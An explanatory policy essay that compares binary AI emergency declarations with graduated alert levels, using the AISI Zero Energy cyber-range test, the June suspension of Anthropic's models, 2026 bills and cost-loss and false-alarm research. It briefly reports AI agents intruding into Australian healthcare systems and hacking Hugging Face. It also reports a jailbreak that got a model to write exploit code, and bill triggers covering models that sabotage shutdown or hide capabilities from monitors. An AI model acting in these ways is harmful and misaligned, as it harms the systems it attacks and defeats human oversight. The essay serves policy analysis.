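# Graduated alert levels as an alternative to a binary AI emergency declaration

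## Emergency declarations, alert levels and evidence of dangerous capability

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, told the United States Senate that artificial intelligence (AI) was a national emergency. In American law a national emergency is a formal status, either in force or not, that gives the president access to exceptional powers. Governments also use alert levels for dangers that grow by degrees. Each level is a step on a scale of danger or readiness, and officials agree on its consequences in advance. Armed forces, volcano observatories and counter-terrorism agencies all use such scales. A graduated scale for AI would let a government respond to a dangerous new capability without declaring an emergency.

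Sanders's declaration changed no law. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, compared it to loudly declaring bankruptcy in a crowded office. No vote followed, and his bill to pause advanced AI had not moved since it went to committee in September. He addressed his demand to Congress, and it had a political purpose. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, described the speech as part of a strategy for the 2028 presidential race, while Gioino saw it as a preview of January, when Democrats take over both chambers.

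### What a declaration does

The U.S. *National Emergencies Act* (1976) leaves the declaration of a national emergency to the president, who must send it to Congress at once and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Emergency powers in other statutes take effect only after he has done so.

An emergency declaration gets its legal force from those other statutes. Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that the Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, although modern presidents have increasingly claimed inherent ones. Congress has instead passed many laws that lie dormant in normal times. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has identified 137 statutory powers that may become available when the president declares a national emergency. It counts another 13 that become available when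 Congress declares one, which a single senator cannot do by giving a speech.

The president must also name the provisions of law under which he or his officers will act, either in the declaration or in a later executive order. The declaration makes no emergency powers available until he does. In 2019, for example, Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border after Congress had refused to fund a wall there, according to Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained*. One of the powers he then invoked to help build the wall was a provision on military construction.

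An emergency can end in three ways. The president can end it by proclamation. Congress can enact a joint resolution ending it, and each chamber must meet every six months to consider a vote on one. Otherwise, the emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding ninety days that it will continue.

Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. Both chambers voted in 2019 to overturn the border emergency. Trump vetoed the measure, and its supporters lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

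The anniversary rule sets an expiry date, on which a measure lapses unless someone renews it. Congress had good reason to want one, because its committees had discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. The same account mentions experts who argue that the yearly renewal has since become pro forma, and there is plenty of evidence for their view. In The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November, the president extended for another year an emergency that Jimmy Carter had declared in November 1979. A second Iran emergency, from 1995, has its own renewal date. The Preamble counted no fewer than 48 emergencies in force at once.

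Emergencies do sometimes expire. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists an emergency, declared in June 2000 over Russian uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons, that expired in June 2013 because the president did not renew it. But a year earlier the president had declared a new emergency that in practice protected the same property.

An emergency is either in force or not, and the Act has no lesser status in which a smaller set of measures would apply. A president can still adjust the response by invoking one modest provision or a dozen sweeping ones, but he makes that choice after the declaration and at his own discretion. A hospital or a software company therefore cannot look up beforehand what a mild AI emergency would require of it, and an official with worrying but incomplete evidence cannot request a lesser declaration.

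### The parts of an alert level

An alert level in the full sense has five parts, without which a colour or number is only a label. The table lists each part beside its nearest counterpart in an American emergency declaration.

| Part | What officials settle in advance | Counterpart in a national emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The evidence or event that moves the alert from one level to another | The Act has no definition of an emergency; the president judges |
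| Issuer | Who may change the level | The president |
| Audience | Who receives the alert and has to act on it | Congress, and readers of the Federal Register |
| Action package | The measures that go with the level | Whichever statutory powers the president names |
| Rule for coming down | The evidence, decision or date that lowers the level | Proclamation, joint resolution, or an anniversary without renewal |

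An emergency declaration has a clear issuer and a detailed rule for ending it, although presidents have weakened that rule in practice. Its trigger and the actions that follow are poorly defined, and these are the two parts that would tie a response to a particular piece of evidence. Some of the underlying statutes set their own tests, but these can be broad. The Iran emergency, for instance, rests on an "unusual and extraordinary threat". For AI, the trigger is the hard part because the most useful evidence may arrive before anyone has been harmed.

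### Evidence of capability and evidence of harm

Capability evidence consists of test results or observed behaviour that show what an AI system can do before it has caused the harm in question. For example, the day before Sanders spoke, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

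Zero Energy is a cyber range, a practice network on which testers can stage attacks safely. It simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, managers and research division. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

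Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. Its task was to gain control of the research division by recovering the administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password. AISI gave the models this objective but no route to it, and planted no weaknesses for them to find. The models worked by experiment and wrote or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

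Eight months earlier, in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI range, a weakly defended network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours for the same attack. AISI wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Zero Energy was part of AISI's effort to find out.

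Several features of the test limit what the December result proves. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the test did not measure what a member of the public could do with the released versions. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or incident response, and one Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, because they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual now that most organisations rely on cloud services. However, AISI regards the result as a minimum, and Help Net Security notes that bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve it.

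Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a roughly accurate account of the results' limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him warning that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones.

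The test caused no harm, since the company was fictional and nobody lost data or money. For a capability like this to hurt anyone, a person with bad intentions has to get hold of the model and defeat its safeguards (or the model has to act outside its instructions), the target has to be weak enough, and the defenders have to fail. Each of these steps is uncertain, and a test with the safeguards off and no defenders can't show whether any of them would happen.

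Harm is plainly serious evidence, but it comes late and its cause may be unclear. Engadget mentions that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had been down for days after an AI-powered hack. People were still guessing whether AI had also caused the wider run of outages that autumn.

Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders's speech cited disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's healthcare system. He also cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. An investigator can establish what happened in an intrusion, but Hinton's figure is an expert's forecast, which no test can confirm in time. Evidence of dangerous capability falls between the two, because it is repeatable,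 like a measurement, but what it implies outside the laboratory is a matter of judgement. A speech can combine all three, but an official deciding whether to raise an alert has to keep them separate, since each would justify a different response.

### Danger, readiness and harm

Scales also differ in what they measure, and people easily confuse them. A danger scale grades how great officials judge the threat ahead to be, while a readiness scale grades how much protection is in place. Some systems use a separate level for each, called a threat level and a response level. A severity scale grades an event by its actual or expected harm.

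The Zero Energy result would affect each type of scale differently. It is a reason to raise a threat level, but it would not change a response level until people acted on it, for example by patching servers or putting more staff on watch. It would not register at all on a severity scale that measures actual damage, so a government with only that scale would have had no way to record it. Threat and response levels can also move independently. If British companies all hardened their networks next month, readiness would rise without any change in the models' capabilities.

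The NCSC's December warning already had most of the parts of an alert. Its trigger was the AISI test, its audience was British organisations, and it included something close to an action package: cut internet access for services that do not need it, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and take offline any old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. Haigh conceded that only the urgency of this advice was new. As Infosecurity Magazine reported it, however, the advice came with no alert level and no rule for lowering the alert. A hospital that takes an old records system offline in December would want to know what would allow it to switch the system back on, and whether the next warning will be more serious than this one.

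### The case against sounding the alarm

The case for a graduated scale over a binary emergency declaration depends on whether alert levels allow a proportionate response to evidence of dangerous capability before harm occurs, and on what makes people stop believing the alerts.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, raised the second of these in its reply to Sanders. It granted that he had invoked no emergency powers but objected to his rhetoric. It argued that claiming an AI emergency now could be a "boy who cried wolf" moment if a real one came later. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after false alarms. Cato's commentator described Sanders's claim as the latest in a long line of false alarms, from the "thinking machines" of the 1950s to the Y2K computer fault and the fear in 2019 of releasing GPT-2, a language model that now seems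 basic.

The historical list is weaker than it looks, because a warning that people act on can seem unnecessary afterwards. Programmers spent years repairing the Y2K fault before the date arrived, so the lack of disaster may be due as much to their repairs as to any exaggeration of the risk. The point about credibility still holds, since people who saw no disaster may trust the next warning less, whatever the reason.

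Cato's other objection is that precaution stops things from being built. The commentator thinks Sanders's approach would eliminate the best outcomes along with the worst. Sanders said that AI might well turn out safely without new safeguards, but that he "would rather be safe than sorry". The two disagree about whether a false alarm is worse than a miss (a danger that comes without warning). They also have different remedies in mind, and a false alarm would do much more harm if it led to a pause on advanced AI than if it led to an instruction to patch servers.

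Cato wanted conversations now about how to respond to a true AI emergency and how to limit government power in one. It quoted the novelist Robert Heinlein's remark about the permanence of temporary emergencies, which the Iran notice supports. But its leading example of a real emergency was a widespread cyberattack, and by then the harm has begun. Intermediate levels would mostly cover the situations between the Zero Energy result and an attack of that kind. An official who took both Cato's warning and AISI's evidence seriously would probably want a step that operators act on and that the government can withdraw without embarrassment. It is less clear that such a step would avoid the cry-wolf effect. A low alert is easier to issue than an emergency declaration, so officials may issue more of them, and people can learn to ignore low alerts too.

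## How the United States has acted on AI without alert levels

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced systems. By the evening of the order, nobody could use them. Officials had some evidence of a dangerous capability but no scale for rating it. They chose a severe measure, negotiated for eighteen days and withdrew it. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would give such decisions a firmer legal basis, but the main ones still make compulsory action depend on a single threshold.

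### The June suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anyone who got around Fable 5's safeguards might therefore gain hacking abilities that Anthropic had meant only for those partners.

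Researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. This was weak evidence about the model's capabilities if Anthropic's own tests are right. The company found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

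Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and officials have described their own assessment only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers at that center have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

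The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

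Lutnick did not need a national emergency to do this. He relied on two provisions of export-control law, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, from 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Kessler said that a letter giving such notice does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

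Lawyers doubted that the law extended that far. A Fable 5 user receives answers over the internet and never sees the model's code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Mayer Brown notes that BIS had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the government's emergency sanctions powers would have been an even weaker legal basis. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Congress will probably have to write a clearer power before an alert level's action package can include suspending a model.

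The first letter had no expiry date and applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to rescind it. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked about the evidence, the date of the first warning to Anthropic and whether other models had the same capability.

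Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations, while Fable 5 remained restricted. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. It had also promised the government early access to new models and faster reports of serious jailbreaks.

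Lutnick's notice of withdrawal referred to a BIS evaluation of the risks the models now presented. In September he was blunter about why the administration trusted Anthropic again. "They've done what we asked," he said in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). A developer could learn very little from either explanation about what would end such an order.

### The steps that officials could have taken first

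Officials could have asked Anthropic to fix the flaw before they ordered anything, but it is unclear how seriously they tried. Axios reports that the administration believed the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration contacted the company on Friday, the day of the order (carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The same person said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

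A second possibility was to limit access to organisations the government trusted. Lutnick did this on 26 June, when he relaxed the full control. On the same day, another developer started with such a limit at the government's request, releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government could also have restricted Fable 5 alone, since the reported jailbreak concerned that model and Mythos 5 was already limited to selected partners.

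Ten days before the letter, Donald Trump had signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model would become a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. But agencies had 60 days to set up this procedure, so on 12 June there was no threshold to apply.

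The scheme is also voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take the voluntary route. The government can therefore ask a company to cooperate or impose an export control. Officials can improvise a measure between the two, as Lutnick did, but developers have no published rules for such measures. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical parameters, so that every company would know which capabilities worried the government.

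Anthropic drew a similar lesson and proposed a way of scoring jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. The government might well have scored it differently. A common scale would have made the disagreement easier to see, but someone other than the developer would still have had to do the scoring.

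### The thresholds in the bills of 2026

Two of the four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick later led bills, both introduced on 23 July. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Another incident had occurred earlier that month, when OpenAI's agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face.

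The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carry out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

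The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes how an order would work, with protections for developers that Anthropic did not have in June. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to rescind it once the developer met those conditions. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and the secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing.

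Below the threshold, the bill relies on disclosure and inspection. Large developers would publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report critical safety incidents. The very largest would also retain a licensed outside assessor with access to their unredacted records. The assessor would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. If the assessor found a worrying capability but no imminent catastrophe, the developer would still have these duties and face fines for neglecting them. The sponsors' summary describes no power for the secretary to delay the model's release by a week or limit its first users.

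The threshold may be lower than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the catastrophe itself can still be some way off. A cautious secretary could argue that a model able to break into a hardened network, as OpenAI's models did in the British Zero Energy test, already meets this definition, and then impose a mild restriction. A secretary who read the definition more strictly could conclude that no laboratory result meets it. The choice between these readings would matter more than the distinction between suspending and restricting.

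Anthropic has drafted its own bill. According to Politico, the draft requires a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, much as the FRONTIER Act does. It also requires a report within 72 hours and a court order. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from another letter like Lutnick's, but would also make the threshold harder to meet with test results alone.

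The AI Kill Switch Act would allow graduated responses, despite its name. It would require developers of the most powerful commercial systems to be able to shut them down and to take lesser measures, such as blocking suspicious accounts, cutting a model's computing power or disabling one of its capabilities. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the homeland security secretary could order such measures after a "covered incident", in proportion to its severity and urgency. A company might first have to limit access, with a full shutdown as the last resort.

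The only threshold here is a covered incident. This could be a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its capabilities from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. It could also be unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Most of the reported triggers concern models that escape control, and some don't require any harm. The models in the Zero Energy test did what the testers told them to do, so their conduct probably would not count. Without a covered incident, a developer would have to maintain its controls but could otherwise carry on as before.

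A separate Moran bill comes closer to using capability evidence as a trigger. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a duty to report dangerous discoveries, including capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the gravest reports within 48 hours. The bill would get evidence to the government quickly, as an alert scale would also require, but the reported provisions don't tie any protective measures to that evidence.

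None of these bills had become law by autumn. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed Obernolte's bill still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed both House bills as under consideration and described substantive action as unlikely in the near term. Senators left for their pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

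### Frazier's limits on emergency powers

Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, worries that fear of catastrophe will make emergency powers normal before any emergency has occurred. He is mainly concerned with state governors. Legislators wrote many state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, and these laws often treat any man-made threat to life or property as a disaster. Under many of them, a governor who declares a disaster can suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

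Frazier wants legislatures to set limits now on governors' emergency powers over AI. To declare an emergency, a governor would need an objective, verifiable finding, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's internal warning that no outsider had examined would not be enough. The declaration would lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it, and every renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list the powers that apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones. He points out that several states imposed similar limits during the COVID-19 pandemic only after governors had used their powers, which made the reforms needlessly partisan.

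A published scale could meet much of this, because it would fix the triggers and measures in advance and an independent body could make the findings. However, Frazier's example of a suitable incident, an AI-based disruption of the power grid, is harm that has already happened. He would probably not accept the Zero Energy result as grounds for emergency powers, even though it is independent and repeatable, and he would have a good case. But measures at a low alert level, such as advice to patch servers within hours or a request for early access to a model, don't require those powers.

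A scale is more likely to normalise emergency measures if each level adds a few compulsory powers. Officials could then keep the country at the second level for years, much as presidents have renewed the Iran emergency since 1979, and each renewal would look modest compared with the highest level. Frazier's rules on expiry and fresh evidence would therefore have to cover every level with compulsory powers.

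Alert levels would also have to cover more than emergency declarations. In June, Lutnick acted by letter under an existing export-control law, without declaring an emergency. His action had no published trigger, vote or expiry date. Tighter rules on declarations might encourage officials to send more such letters. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its own orders the only way the federal government may restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's stated ground was the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future secretary could still cite that ground.

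## When intermediate levels help: costs, probabilities and false alarms

In June, Lutnick took a severe measure on disputed evidence. Whether a milder one would have been better depends on what each would have cost, how much harm each would have prevented and how likely the harm was. Weather forecasters weigh these quantities with the cost-loss model. A small extension of the model shows when a step between doing nothing and declaring an emergency is worth having, and when it makes things worse. The model rests on the assumption that people keep responding to warnings, and researchers disagree about how much they do.

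### The cost-loss model

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) traces the basic model to work by Thompson in 1952. The model has only two options. A road manager, for example, can pay to salt the roads tonight or risk a larger loss if they freeze. If salt costs $1,000 and a freeze on untreated roads costs $5,000, salting is worth the money whenever the chance of a freeze is above 1,000/5,000, or 20 per cent. A manager who follows this rule will often salt roads that don't freeze, but over many winters he will still spend less than one who waits until a freeze is more likely than not.

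A middle level needs one more quantity, because a mild measure usually prevents only part of the harm. Let L be the loss if the danger arrives and nobody has prepared, and let p be the probability that it arrives. Action i costs Cᵢ and averts a share eᵢ of the loss. Its expected cost, meaning the average over many such decisions, is:

Cᵢ + (1 − eᵢ)pL

The government pays Cᵢ whatever happens. The rest is the loss that the action fails to avert, weighted by its probability. Now take a stronger action j, which costs more and averts more. Moving up from i to j pays when

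Cⱼ + (1 − eⱼ)pL < Cᵢ + (1 − eᵢ)pL

and collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p > (Cⱼ − Cᵢ) / ((eⱼ − eᵢ)L)

In words, the probability has to exceed the extra price of the stronger action divided by the extra loss it would avert.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new AI model may make possible a serious attack on hospitals that would cause a loss of 1,000 units of money. At the middle level, hospitals urgently patch their systems and put more security staff on duty. These measures cost 2 units and avert half the loss. Under an emergency declaration, the government suspends the AI model and hospitals disconnect from the internet. These measures cost 30 units and avert 90 per cent of the loss.

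A government that can only declare an emergency or do nothing should declare one when p is above 30/(0.9 × 1,000), or 3.3 per cent. If it also has a middle level, it should move to that level when p is above 2/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4 per cent, and declare an emergency when p is above 28/(0.4 × 1,000), or 7 per cent. The table gives the expected cost of each choice at four probabilities.

| Probability of the attack | Nothing | Middle level | Emergency |
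|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.5 | 30.1 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| 5% | 50 | 27 | 35 |
| 20% | 200 | 102 | 50 |

At a probability of 2 per cent, a government without the middle level is right to do nothing, but the middle level would reduce its expected cost from 20 to 12. At 5 per cent, the same government is right to declare an emergency, though the middle level would reduce its expected cost from 35 to 27. The middle level therefore leads a government to act earlier and to avoid declaring some emergencies. The reduction is largest, nearly 15, at 3.3 per cent, where doing nothing and declaring an emergency have the same expected cost.

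Not every middle level is worth having. There must be some range of p in which it is the cheapest choice, so the threshold for entering it has to lie below the threshold for leaving it:

C₁/(e₁L) < (C₂ − C₁)/((e₂ − e₁)L)

Multiplying out and cancelling reduces the condition to C₁/e₁ < C₂/e₂, so the middle level must avert each unit of loss at a lower cost than the emergency does. In the example the figures are 4 and 33, and the middle level easily meets the condition. If the urgent patching cost 20 instead of 2, its figure would be 40 and it would not meet the condition. It would become better than doing nothing only at a probability of 4 per cent, and at that probability the emergency would already be better still.

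### How a middle level fails

A level that passes this test on paper can still fail in practice. If officials attach no action to it, e is zero and the government pays for an announcement that averts nothing. At p = 2 per cent, such a level costs 22, compared with 20 for making no announcement. The American colour code for terrorism had this problem because it gave the public nothing in particular to do.

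Keeping an alert in place after the risk has fallen is also wasteful. Suppose the hospitals fix the flaw and p falls to 0.1 per cent. The middle level now costs 2.5 and doing nothing costs 1, so the government pays an extra 1.5 in every period until someone cancels the alert. Real warnings can be expensive even when nothing happens. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* puts the time Americans spent under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004 at 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion. Those warnings covered whole counties, even the parts far from the storm. An AI alert to every organisation in the country would also be too broad if only hospitals ran the vulnerable software.

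The worst failure in the example is a middle level that delays an emergency declaration the country needs. At p = 20 per cent, a government that stops at the middle level faces an expected cost of 102, about twice that of declaring an emergency. Officials may stop there because they feel they have done something, or the public may take the lower level as permission to wait.

The environmental magazine Grist reports that heavy rain threatened to cause a mudslide in Montecito, California, a few weeks after the Thomas Fire of 2017. The county told everyone in the "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave. Most of them should have left immediately, but many thought that leaving was optional, and others did not want to evacuate twice in a month. The mudslide killed 23 people. Australian officials had a similar problem in 2019 with the wildfire warning "Watch and Act", which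 the government later admitted had confused people. Both phrases left residents to work out whether to go, so the problem may have been the wording more than the existence of a middle level.

### False alarms and response

A government that followed the example's thresholds perfectly would still look wrong after most alerts. At p = 2 per cent, no attack would follow 49 of every 50 alerts. Even in the United States, where tornado forecasters have radar and decades of records, about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms.

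If people respond less after false alarms, e falls. The middle level is still worth using after a moderate fall. With e down from 0.5 to 0.3, it costs 16 at p = 2 per cent, compared with 20 for doing nothing. The losses would be much larger if people also responded less to emergencies. If e for the emergency level fell from 0.9 to 0.6, an emergency at p = 20 per cent would cost 110 instead of 50, and the extra 60 would cancel the savings from seven middle-level alerts at p = 2 per cent. The case for a low, frequent alert therefore depends a good deal on how strong the cry-wolf effect is.

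Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) provides the most worrying evidence. It compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm rates. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent.

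Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse. False alarms alone are therefore not a reason to warn less. Forecasters have nonetheless raised their threshold for issuing warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the paper he saw merit in cutting false alarms.

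In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people directly whether they had protected themselves, which casualty figures don't show. They completed 804 telephone interviews after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, all within a month of the event. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves, and the odds fell by roughly 2 per cent for each extra percentage point in the ratio.

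Trainor and colleagues rightly urge caution about their findings. Only 11 per cent of the sampled households responded. The false-alarm ratio also varied only from county to county, so the 804 interviews from 17 events provide less evidence about its effect than their number suggests. Respondents hardly noticed the false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the official ratio was above half in most of these areas, and these ratings did not predict what respondents did. Perhaps people form habits without keeping count, but the counties may also have differed in some other way.

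*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect among 4,162 adults surveyed in the south-eastern United States. On average, respondents guessed that 39 per cent of local tornado warnings were false alarms, while the true figure for their counties was about 87 per cent. The true figure did not predict whether they reported taking protective action, and people who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, although 44 per cent also said it would make them more critical. Respondents mostly recalled feeling relief and gratitude.

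These answers are weaker evidence than they look, because people remember their own behaviour favourably and like to think they would act sensibly. About 30 per cent of the respondents also lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm, and with so many at the maximum false-alarm rate, the surveys were less likely to detect an effect. Still, older studies of hurricanes and floods also found little sign that false alarms change behaviour, and one analysis of hurricane evacuations, which LeClerc cites, found that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again.

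### An experiment with salt and ice

In field studies, areas with many false alarms also differ in other ways. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning false alarms at random. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play a road manager for 60 nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and the penalty for an untreated freeze was $5,000. A computer advised them when to salt, using a different threshold for each group, and some participants also received the probability of a freeze. According to LeClerc's dissertation, 388 students took part, and he analysed the results of 354.

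| Computer advises salt when the chance of a freeze reaches | False alarms, as a share of advice to salt | Freezes without advice to salt, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students made the same choices as those who received no advice. The group with the most false alarms trusted the computer least and made the worst decisions, so there was a cry-wolf effect. But the group with the fewest false alarms, whose computer had missed 11 of the 18 freezes, followed the advice least, even though it gave the highest trust ratings. People's stated trust in a warning is therefore a poor guide to whether they will act on it.

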